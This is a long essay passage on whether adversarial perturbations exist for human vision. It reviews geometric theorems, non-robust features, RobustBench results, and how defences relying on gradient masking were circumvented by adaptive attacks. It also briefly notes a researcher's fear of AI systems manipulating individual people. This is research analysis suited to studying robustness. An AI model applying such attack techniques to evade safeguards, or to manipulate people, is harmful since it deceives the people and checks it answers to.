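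Let $L$ be the greatest distance that the image can move for each unit of change in the list. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then more than 80% of images lie within $2L$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. After rescaling, a typical image has a norm of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the list. If $L$ were 1, for example, the change needed to reach a differently labeled image would be at most 20% of the typical norm for a list of 100 numbers, and at most 2% for a list of 10,000.

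Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound using real image generators that take 100 numbers as input. They found that, for any classifier, a change of at most 10% of the image's norm can change the answer on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. For photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36%. In a picture whose pixel values are near the middle of the scale, a 10% change averages about 13 steps out of 255 per value, slightly more than Yuan and colleagues allowed for their altered faces. Changes several hundred times smaller than the CIFAR-10 bound fooled ordinary networks, and changes about 50 times smaller fooled a network that had been made more robust. This kind of geometry therefore explains little of these networks' vulnerability.

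Under the same assumptions, adversarial changes can also transfer: if two classifiers agree on nearly all images, then for most images a single small change alters both their answers. The classifiers could be a network and a person, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the change, and "small" has the same meaning as before.

Some later work proves vulnerability only for particular classifiers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves it for networks with random weights, and cites earlier proofs for trained networks with two layers. These proofs avoid some assumptions about images, but they depend on the network's design, so they don't apply directly to a brain.

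### When a robust classifier exists

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) assume that people are quite robust and ask what images must be like for a robust classifier to exist.

The theorems prove that at least one class must have nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. An image is safe only if it lies inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, farther from the edge than the attacker can move it. In high dimensions, almost none of a region's volume is that far from the edge. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 150,528 dimensions by 1% leaves only about $10^{-657}$ of its volume.

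Small regions are not enough, because two classes might share one. But Pal and colleagues also prove that if each class keeps mostly to a region of its own, and few of its images come within twice the budget of another class's region, then a robust classifier exists. (They call this property "concentration" too, which is confusing. Their data gather in small regions, whereas concentration of measure requires data spread so evenly that every large set is close to nearly everything.)

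These theorems show that robustness is possible for some kinds of data. They aren't evidence that people are robust, because Pal and colleagues assume human robustness to infer that natural images are concentrated in small regions.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four collections of images. They compared each training image with the nearest one from a different class, using the L-infinity norm on the 0-to-1 scale:

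| Collection | Budget usual in attacks | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two collections, they excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. They then proved that if classes are separated by a given distance, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class makes no errors and withstands any change smaller than half that distance. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is 0.106, or 27 steps out of 255. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that classes are also separated in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

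The measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose we split the sphere in 500 dimensions into two classes, a northern and a southern half. There is no gap between them, and half of all points lie within about 0.03 of the boundary. But Gilmer and colleagues found that even the closest two of 10,000 random points on this sphere are about 1.25 apart, so the same kind of measurement would make the two classes look widely separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular images and not everything that could occur, but they argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since they found almost none. This doesn't follow, because points close to the boundary can be very common even when no two sampled points are close to each other, as on the divided sphere.

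A gap between classes also doesn't make the robust classifier easy to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are separated, an image can be closer to an example of another class than to any example of its own. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* explains that this happens with the two concentric spheres. The nearest known example to a point on the outer sphere is usually on the inner sphere, so labelling a new point by its nearest known example fails. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof succeeds because it is defined using every possible member of each class.

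The two spheres also show that the theorems on both sides can be true of the same data. The rule with its boundary at 1.15 makes no errors and withstands any change smaller than 0.15, so a robust classifier exists. But in 150,528 dimensions, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still be far less robust. If it misclassifies even a millionth of the inner sphere, half of that sphere's points lie within about 0.012 of an error.

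### Do the theorems apply to people?

Most of the theorems are alarming only if images spread out in a great many directions. We can test whether they do without using a classifier. Suppose that photographs spread out like points on one large sphere in 150,528 dimensions, with two random photographs about 130 apart, as in ImageNet, and that one in a thousand really shows a crocodile. Half of all photographs would then lie within about 0.7 of a real crocodile photograph, which is less than the change from turning a single black pixel white.

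Photographs as a whole seem very unlikely to spread out in this way. If they did, a typical photograph of bananas would have a photograph of a crocodile very close to it, and Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture would be false. But cameras pointed at bananas and at crocodiles would then routinely produce practically identical pictures, which is very hard to believe.

According to Fawzi and colleagues, either small changes can fool people on any task defined over natural images, or no smooth generator that takes a long list of numbers as input can produce those images. The crocodile calculation favours the second option, because their theorem applies to the true categories as well as to anyone's guesses. They mention that smoothness could fail if each class had its own generator.

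A weaker assumption avoids this objection. Photographs of bananas might vary freely but all be far from photographs of crocodiles, like points on one of two separate spheres. If people misidentify some photographs of bananas, concentration within the class would then mean that most of the others are close to a misidentified one.

How close the errors must be depends on the number of directions in which the photographs vary. If people misread one photograph in a million and the photographs vary in as many as 150,528 directions, half of them would have an error within an L2 distance of about 1.1, which is less than one step per pixel value. With 500 directions, the distance is about 20, or 13 steps per value, which people could probably see. The enlarged digits show that we can't find the number of directions by counting pixels. Real photographs, like the MNIST digits, also vary more in some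 directions than in others, so errors can be much further away than either estimate.

This version also requires people to make errors, and whether they do depends on what counts as the correct label. If the correct label is whatever people say, they make none, and the theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues don't apply. If the correct label is what stood in front of the camera, people surely get at least one photograph in a million wrong. The participants in Yuan and colleagues' analysis misclassified about 3% of unaltered faces. Some mistakes of this kind are probably momentary lapses of attention, though, and an image counts as an error only if people would usually misread it.

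It also matters where those images are. People probably misread photographs mostly because the photographs are dark, blurred or badly cropped, and no tiny change turns a clear photograph into one of those. If this explains all human errors, the misread images may be far from clear photographs, like the 1% of digits that Gilmer and colleagues marked off. But if even a tiny share of them are scattered unnoticed among clear photographs, the theorem for spheres suggests that they could be close to a great many images. Testing people on random photographs probably wouldn't reveal this, just as testing Gilmer and colleagues' network on 20 million random points revealed no errors.

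The theorems of Fawzi and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues count any change of answer, whether or not it is an error, so they apply to anyone who gives different answers to different pictures. But the new answer may be correct. In Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, the nearby picture is one that the generator can produce, so it may be a picture of something else. Their theorem also limits the norm of a change, not how visible it is, and Fawzi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for measures closer to perception.

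None of the theorems shows that small adversarial perturbations exist for people. The strongest versions depend on an assumption about photographs that is almost certainly false, and the estimates made with real generators allow changes well above the limit of 0.01 per pixel that Wichmann and Geirhos set. The possibility results show that a robust classifier can exist for data of the right kind, but they don't show that people are safe. A brain has to arrive at such a classifier through evolution and experience, and the spheres example shows that a learner can easily stop at a solution that is nearly perfect but still fragile.

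## Must a classifier that learns from examples have them?

Several of the theorems assume that a classifier makes some mistakes and show that most images lie close to one that it misclassifies. But a classifier might also become vulnerable by learning its task well. Engineers usually train a network only to label pictures correctly, so training favours any pattern that helps, including ones that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations exploit such patterns. If that is the whole explanation, a learner that ignored those patterns would not be vulnerable.

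### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs in pictures with 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Ear shape gives the right answer 90% of the time. There is also a faint pattern across the whole picture, in which each value averages 0.003 above a baseline for cats and 0.003 below it for dogs. The values also vary independently by about 0.1, so any one of them is nearly useless. But if the classifier adds up all 10,000 differences from the baseline, the total averages 30 for cats and -30 for dogs, with a random variation of only 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The sign of the total is right 99.87% of the time.

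Training only for accuracy rewards a classifier for using the faint pattern. But an attacker can lower each value in a cat picture by 0.006, about one and a half steps on the file's scale, which moves the average total from 30 to -30. A classifier that relies on the total is then wrong 99.87% of the time, although the ears look the same. A classifier that used only the ears would withstand this attack, but it would mislabel 10% of ordinary pictures.

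Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, such as the total in this example. They write the two possible labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and rescale each feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\Delta$:

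$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but not under attack. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the attacker's budget. The faint pattern in the example survives any budget below 0.003 per value and fails at 0.006. Someone who relies only on features that survive a budget of 0.01 could still be vulnerable at 0.05.

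### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To find out whether real pictures contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They gave each picture a new label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the picture under that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

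They made two versions of the set. In one, they chose the new labels at random, so what a person could see in a picture gave almost no clue to its label. In the other, they used a fixed scheme that gave all pictures of one class the label of the same other class. The new networks scored as follows on the unaltered test pictures:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
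| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed scheme gave lower accuracy than the random labels but is better evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network could only have reached 43.7% by relying on the faint patterns that the perturbations had added. The random labels are weaker evidence because a perturbation towards "cat" might also add traces of robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy.

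They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the layer just before a robustified network's final scores responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted picture then contained mainly the features that the robustified network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

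So ordinary training does not always produce a fragile classifier, and much depends on which patterns the training pictures contain. The experiment doesn't show how to get robustness without adversarial training, though, because it used an adversarially trained network to select the features.

Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will affect both. To test this, the researchers trained five network designs on a relabelled set made with one network. That network's perturbations transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the set. If this explanation is right, perturbations computed on a network should affect people only to the extent that people use the same features.

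Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not exploit non-robust features and cannot teach a new network anything useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. A learner that ignored every non-robust feature could still have such bugs. If people have them, they may differ from one brain to the next, and perturbations made to fool networks would probably not trigger them.

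Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple artificial task in which a classifier can learn from examples without becoming vulnerable. Many classifiers solve the task perfectly, and at least one of them is also perfectly robust. Standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier. Adversarial training also learns from examples, but it penalises fragility and finds the robust classifier. Whether the same is possible for photographs is an empirical question.

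### Real patterns or artefacts?

If people do not use these features, they may be missing something real. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) accepts that the features are more than random noise, because they help to label new pictures. But he argues that a useful pattern could be an artefact of the interaction between the input and the method used to process it, rather than a real property of the object.

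Buckner's simplest example is lens flare. The bright spots in a photograph taken towards the sun help to locate the sun, so they are useful for prediction, but their appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. He contrasts this with the feathers of certain birds, which look uniformly dark to most people. The feathers have strong, real contrasts that some animals can see because they have an extra type of colour receptor. Buckner thinks nobody yet knows whether a network's non-robust features are like the flare or like the feathers.

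He proposes three ways to find out. Researchers could trace which design choices in a network produce which features. They could check whether very different learning methods find the same features in the same data. Or they could test whether acting on a feature lets them control anything else, as they would expect if the feature were a real property of the object.

Comparing methods gives a little evidence that the features are not quirks of a single network design. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results when they trained a different design from the one used to build the altered pictures. But all of these designs were neural networks, so they may share artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical, and points out that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

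An attacker can exploit a classifier's reliance on a feature whether or not the feature is an artefact, but the distinction matters for guessing what a brain would learn. Artefacts of a network's processing need not arise in a brain, although the brain could have artefacts of its own. Buckner's example is a migraine aura that reliably appeared when he cycled through a particular sunlit forest. Real patterns in the light from cats and dogs are available to any learner with sharp enough vision, so if people don't use them, there should be a reason.

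Buckner mentions limited visual acuity as one possible reason. He also discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, because tracking some properties helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. That could explain why people find the shape of an ear more striking than a faint regularity across thousands of points. But the regularity could still be real, and human vision could still use it.

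### Yudkowsky and Christiano on hidden irregularities

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about whether better training could remove adversarial perturbations. Zack M. Davis quotes the exchange in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

Yudkowsky expected gradient-based training to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function a network learns, meaning special inputs that look typical of the training data but receive the wrong label. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also predicted that, by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning, nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.

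Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to label every perturbed version of a picture correctly than to label most ordinary pictures correctly. He thought that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably produce a network that withstands adversarial perturbations. He did not say how much would be enough, so a failure at any particular size would not refute his guess.

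Davis leans towards Christiano's view, though he calls his eyes "inexpert". He points to a robustified network that Mądry and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits. Its accuracy held up fairly well until the L2 budget reached about 4, and the perturbations that then fooled it made changes people would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. He gives more weight to an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which perturbations computed on robustified networks also changed people's answers. Davis infers that adversarial perturbations come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could remove them.

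Several readers were less optimistic. One thought that adversarial training only makes a network rely less on particular features, without fixing the underlying cause. This reader added that trainers must decide in advance which changes an attacker may make, and that they usually assume none of these changes alters a picture's correct label. That assumption fails when the allowed changes are large.

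One reader argued that very large networks rely more on shape, as people do, but conceded that adversarial examples still exist for them and will merely look less strange. Another doubted that most real categories have boundaries smooth enough for a robust classifier to exist, and gave the example of business plans, where a tiny change can decide whether a company succeeds. Someone replied that each plan still has a correct answer, and that the difficulty is in approximating it. The smoothness objection seems weaker for cats and dogs, since few people would expect a tiny change in a real cat's appearance to turn it into a dog.

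### How robust are the best networks now?

The main public record of progress is RobustBench, a leaderboard of networks trained to resist attack. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The most robust network in each category had these scores:

| Pictures | Budget (0-to-1 scale) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
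|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |

The 75.3% on CIFAR-10 improves on the 50.0% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 against a weaker attack with the same budget. But on ImageNet, the attacks still change the best network's answer on about one in five of the photographs it would otherwise label correctly. Their budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, is only slightly larger than the 0.01 that Wichmann and Geirhos specify for people.

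Robustness also reduces accuracy. The most robust ImageNet network is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the best ordinary network. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared all 30 robustified ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of matching designs and found an average loss in accuracy of 8.5 points. Adversarial training also takes more computation. With a seven-step attack, each update needs about eight passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

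The accuracies under attack are only upper limits. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack and retested more than 50 defended networks, they found that the robustness of most had been overstated by more than 10 points. The review also describes a test in which Dai and colleagues applied nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths, to 16 networks. When a network got credit for a picture only if it withstood every attack, its accuracy was below random guessing.

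So far, Yudkowsky's prediction has held up better. Several companies are openly trying to build general AI with machine learning, and no network in Bunzel's comparison combines the accuracy of the best ordinary networks with robustness to small perturbations. These results don't refute Christiano, who never claimed that the networks of the 2020s would be large enough. Robustness has improved considerably, and some of the remaining failures may be on pictures that the perturbation made ambiguous to people too. But the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the results across many kinds of attack suggest that training against one kind does not remove the weakness in general.

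### What carries over to people?

The experiments show that standard image datasets contain useful non-robust features, that ordinary networks rely on them, and that adversarial training reduces this reliance. The experiments didn't test whether people also rely on such features. Ilyas and colleagues describe the features as incomprehensible to people. The features clearly don't dominate human judgments, but they might still have some influence. One reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that they have a weak effect on people, and cites an experiment on human perception.

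People also see far more than a network does. Another reader estimated that ten years of vision, at 60 frames a second for 12 hours a day, amount to nearly 9.5 billion frames, while ImageNet has about 10 million pictures. If Christiano is right that robustness takes more data and capacity, this might make people more robust. The comparison is rough, because people do not see in frames, successive views are nearly identical, and very few are labelled. Christiano also assumed adversarial training, which people do not get from seeing more ordinary scenes.

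Human vision is noisy, but the cat-and-dog example suggests that a learner with noisy eyes could still gain a lot from a non-robust feature. If the eye added independent noise of 0.1 to every value, as much as the values already vary, the total would still give the right answer about 98% of the time, because most of the noise cancels in the sum. The noise would have to be about twice as large before the ears became more reliable than the total.

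Movement may help more. As the eye and the object move, a pattern tied to fixed positions in the image falls on different receptors, so it stops being a reliable clue. But a faint texture on an animal's fur moves with the animal, so it could remain one. Engineers commonly train networks on shifted and mirrored copies of pictures, and these networks remain vulnerable. This is some evidence that small shifts are not enough, but little evidence about the effect of learning from years of continuous motion.

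Evolution could have provided something like adversarial training. Many animals and plants survive by looking like something else, and their predators and prey do better if they see through the disguise. Over many generations, this might have selected for vision that is hard to fool. But one reader of Davis's essay cites camouflage as evidence that brains *are* vulnerable, and camouflage often works, which supports that reading too. Neither argument includes evidence about small perturbations.

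This kind of selection may not protect people against computed perturbations. Moths can evolve new wing patterns, but they cannot control every point of the image in a bird's eye, and their disguise has to work from many distances and angles. Mutation and selection also search by trial and error, without gradients. Our ancestors therefore faced visible disguises on real surfaces, while an attacker with a computer can make tiny, coordinated changes to every pixel of a fixed picture. Networks trained against one kind of attack often fail against another, and vision that evolved to detect camouflage may have the same weakness.

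## Would access to the brain's gradients be enough to construct them?

To compute tiny, coordinated changes that would fool a particular person, an attacker would need to know how that person's judgments respond to every pixel. Nobody knows this. Some people think that human vision looks robust only for this reason. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The visual system turns images into judgments, such as "this is a cat".
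2. The probability of each judgment varies with the pixel values, so it has a gradient.
3. Networks can look robust until someone attacks them through their own gradients.
4. Nobody has attacked a person that way.
5. So nobody has properly tested how robust people are.

The premises seem right, and the conclusion follows if "properly" means "through their own gradients". Researchers have tested people with perturbations computed on surrogate models, but that can be a much weaker test than using the subject's own gradients, as it was for the robustified network Mądry and colleagues trained.

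However, an untested system may be robust. The conclusion that people are vulnerable also requires assuming that the perturbations exist, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

### The exchange under Fort's essay

In his essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Stanislav Fort disagrees with the view that white-box access to the brain would let us compute how a person's judgment changes with the visual scene and use this to craft perturbations. He thinks that "no such perturbations exist in general", and that the failure to find them isn't just bad luck. In his view, no small modification to a picture of a cat would make people see it as, for example, a rocket. He believes that human vision works in a fundamentally different and better way than machine vision, but he doesn't offer a proof.

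In the comments, a reader quoted Fort's sentence and described a counterexample from memory. One picture was clearly of a man and the other of a woman, but in 15 seconds of looking the reader had noticed no significant difference between them except a slight one in hue. The reader could not find the pictures again. The thread also links to a pair of pictures in which another reader, after about 45 seconds, listed differences in the hairline, the shadows on the nose, the eyebrows and the jaw.

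This example is weak evidence against Fort. People can overlook a difference that is large by any norm, and nobody in the thread measured the difference here. Even if it was tiny, men's and women's faces are neighbouring classes with many faces near the border, so the example would support only the some-to-some claim. Fort qualified his claim with "in general", which allows for such cases.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, said one of his largest medium-term fears about AI is that it will allow targeted manipulation of people. He imagines a system that generates video, audio and text live for one person's brain, based on that person's online history, and doubts he could resist it. He suggests adversarial perturbations may show that such precise control of a neural system is possible. In the experiment he described, perturbations of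 at most 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale biased people's choices between two pictures by 2 to 3%.

A bias of this size suggests that human judgments respond to some very small changes, but it falls far short of control. Sohl-Dickstein's fear also doesn't depend on small perturbations, because a system that is free to show a person anything has no perturbation budget. It could manipulate people by ordinary persuasion even if Fort is right.

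In another online discussion, one participant said they had a hunch that a system as complicated as the brain must be exploitable somehow. They also remarked that perturbations that work on networks trained on different data seem to look more reasonable to people. An opponent took this remark as strong evidence against the hunch, arguing that a perturbation that works on minds with very different designs must exploit something shared by anyone who has learned to see well, rather than an accident of wiring. This is a good reason to expect widely transferable perturbations to make some sense to people. But we can infer little from it about perturbations that exploit a quirk of one person's brain, which are the ones an attacker would most need white-box access to find.

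A third participant doubted that the brain could tell pixel-level changes from noise. But thousands of coordinated changes can add up even when noise hides each one, as with the faint pattern that separated cats from dogs in the earlier example. Whether they add up in human vision depends on how strongly they affect people's judgments.

### How steep are human judgments?

Access to a classifier's gradients helps an attacker find perturbations that already exist. It does not create them. To see what it adds, consider the margin, which is the score of the class that the classifier chose minus the score of the runner-up. If the scores changed at a constant rate, the L2 distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary would be

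$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert\nabla (f_c-f_j)(x)\rVert_2},$$

where $f_c$ and $f_j$ are the two scores. The top of the fraction is the margin, and the bottom, the norm of the gradient, is the slope in the steepest direction.

Suppose the margin is 10. If the gradient's norm is 20, the boundary is 0.5 away. In an image with 150,528 values, that could mean changing each value by a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. If the norm is one third, the boundary is 30 away, or about 20 steps per value.

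An attacker who tried random directions instead of following the gradient would typically have to go 388 times as far. For the steep classifier, this distance is 194, more than the usual distance between two unrelated photographs, so the classifier might look perfectly robust until someone computed its gradient. For the shallow classifier, even an attacker who knew everything about it would need a change of 30.

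The formula is only an estimate, because the slope can change as the perturbation grows. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) turned it into a guarantee by dividing the margin by the steepest slope anywhere in a region around the image, instead of the slope at the image itself. No perturbation that stays within the region and is smaller than the result can change the answer, regardless of what the attacker knows. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have such guarantees, points out that the limit on the slope has to apply to the scores, because the label jumps at the boundary.

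People don't report scores, but their choice probabilities can play the same role. Suppose that someone who must choose between "cat" and "dog" says "cat" 99% of the time. We can define the margin as the logarithm of the odds:

$$m(x)=\ln\frac{p(\text{cat}\mid x)}{p(\text{dog}\mid x)}=\ln 99\approx 4.6.$$

Wichmann and Geirhos allow each pixel value to change by up to 0.01, which limits the L2 distance to 3.9. A perturbation can reach the boundary within that distance only if the log-odds fall by at least about 1.2 per unit of distance on average. If they never change by more than 0.5 per unit near this picture, the boundary is at least 9.2 away, so no perturbation within the limit can reach it. If they fall by 5 per unit all the way to the boundary, it is only 0.9 away.

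Fort and his opponents therefore disagree about how steeply human choice probabilities change in the direction where they change fastest. Premise 2 is true whether that slope is steep or shallow, because there is a gradient in both cases.

Ordinary experiments can easily miss a steep slope. When a person answers "cat" 99% of the time, a small shift in the log-odds changes the choice probability only about a twenty-fifth as much as it would at 50%. People's answers to clear pictures would therefore look stable even if the decision boundary were close. Similarly, when a neural network's output is nearly certain, its computed gradient can shrink to zero even though a small perturbation would still change the answer.

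### Defences that only looked robust

The best precedent for the white-box argument comes from failed attempts to protect networks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine methods accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, most of them proposed as defences. Seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers defeated six completely and one partially while staying within the perturbation limits the designers had set, and they reduced accuracy to zero in four cases.

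Some of the seven used steps with no useful derivative. Others used random choices, or chains of computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. In each case, the researchers found another way to estimate a useful direction.

Later designers knew about the problem and tried to attack their own defences, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences whose designers had tried tailored attacks.

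The closest parallel to human vision is a defence partly inspired by the eye. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that microsaccades, the tiny involuntary movements our eyes constantly make, make vision more robust. To imitate them, they gave a network several copies of each picture at once, at different resolutions and with random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour.

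They also noticed that when an attack makes a network call a dog a car, the network's earlier layers mostly still respond as if to a dog. So they combined the predictions of many layers, using a rule called CrossMax that prevents any one layer from determining the answer on its own. Without any adversarial training, their best network scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 (about 0.031).

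Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and designed a stronger attack. The table shows how accuracy fell on 100 pictures from each collection as they improved it, with the same budget of 8/255 throughout:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
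| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, with gradients from a copy that replaces CrossMax with a simple average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

They also tested the original attack on a network where a perturbation was certain to exist. They changed the final layer so that every picture had a differently labelled image close by, and the attack found one only 60% of the time.

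The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy close to zero because of a programming error. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the changes could grow to 160/255. Fort discovered the mistake, and in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) he reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of his network under a correctly limited attack. That is higher than the 13.8% in the table, but less than half of what he and Lakshminarayanan first reported.

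So a system with noisy, moving input can look much more robust than it is, which supports premise 3. The result also shows that a common argument for robustness is unreliable. Large changes computed on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network looked like the target class to people, as they often do for robust networks, but small changes still fooled the network easily.

But we can't tell from these precedents whether people are vulnerable. The two methods in Athalye and colleagues' study that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, so some systems that withstand weak attacks also partly withstand strong ones. The designers of the failed defences also started with networks they knew to be fragile, whereas nobody knows whether human vision is fragile.

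Fort's note also describes an informal test on people. He showed a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 pictures that he had changed within the budget of 8/255 so that the network classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Given a few classes to choose from, most of the audience chose the same labels as the network. Fort concludes that some successful attacks may change what a picture shows. His example seems to conflict with his earlier claim that no small perturbations exist for people in general, but it doesn't refute it, because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and he doesn't report how the audience labelled the originals.

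### What is the gradient of an observer who keeps changing?

White-box access to an ordinary network gives an exact gradient because the network responds to the same picture in the same way each time. A person's response also depends on random activity in the nervous system, where the eyes point, and what the person has recently seen. An attacker who wants a picture that works reliably needs the gradient of the choice probability averaged over all these factors.

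Athalye and colleagues handle randomness in networks in this way, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If $z$ stands for the noise, eye position and recent history on one viewing, and $F_t(x,z)$ for the probability of answering $t$ on that viewing, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_z[F_t(x,z)] = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_x F_t(x,z)].$$

The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws of $z$ and takes the mean.

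This works only if $F_t$ varies smoothly with the pixels. If $z$ includes every source of randomness, the person's answer on that viewing is fixed, and $F_t$ is either 0 or 1. Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so averaging the gradients gives zero, even though the choice probability varies smoothly. The attacker therefore has to differentiate a graded signal inside the brain, such as the strength of the evidence for "dog" just before the decision.

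Eye movements matter a great deal here because even the smallest microsaccades move the image by more than the finest detail the eye can see. According to Fort and Lakshminarayanan, microsaccades range from about 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while the centre of the visual field can resolve about 1 arcminute.

A perturbation might alternate between light and dark from one pixel to the next. If the image shifts by one pixel on the retina, every light point lands where a dark one was and the effect reverses, so the average effect over both positions is zero. The same shift would hardly change the effect of a pattern of light and dark patches 50 pixels wide. The averaged gradient therefore mostly keeps the directions that work from many eye positions.

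The averaged gradient is never longer than the average length of the individual gradients, and it may be much shorter. So noise and movement can protect an observer either by hiding a steep slope from an attacker who looks at only one viewing, which is gradient masking, or by flattening the average slope, which is real robustness.

Noise can protect a network by obscuring its gradient or by making it more robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that defences that inject noise often work mainly by obscuring the gradient. But Zhang and colleagues describe randomised smoothing, which combines a network's answers to many noisy copies of a picture, often about 1,000, and gives a probabilistic guarantee of robustness. We would have to measure the averaged slope to find out which kind of protection people have.

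### Measuring the slope from behaviour

In principle, we can measure the effect of a slight change to a picture without looking inside the brain. We show someone the original and the changed version many times, equally often, and compare the share of "dog" answers. But a single answer contains very little information.

Suppose that the person says "dog" about half the time and that the change shifts this by one percentage point. With $n$ trials for each version, the standard error of the difference is

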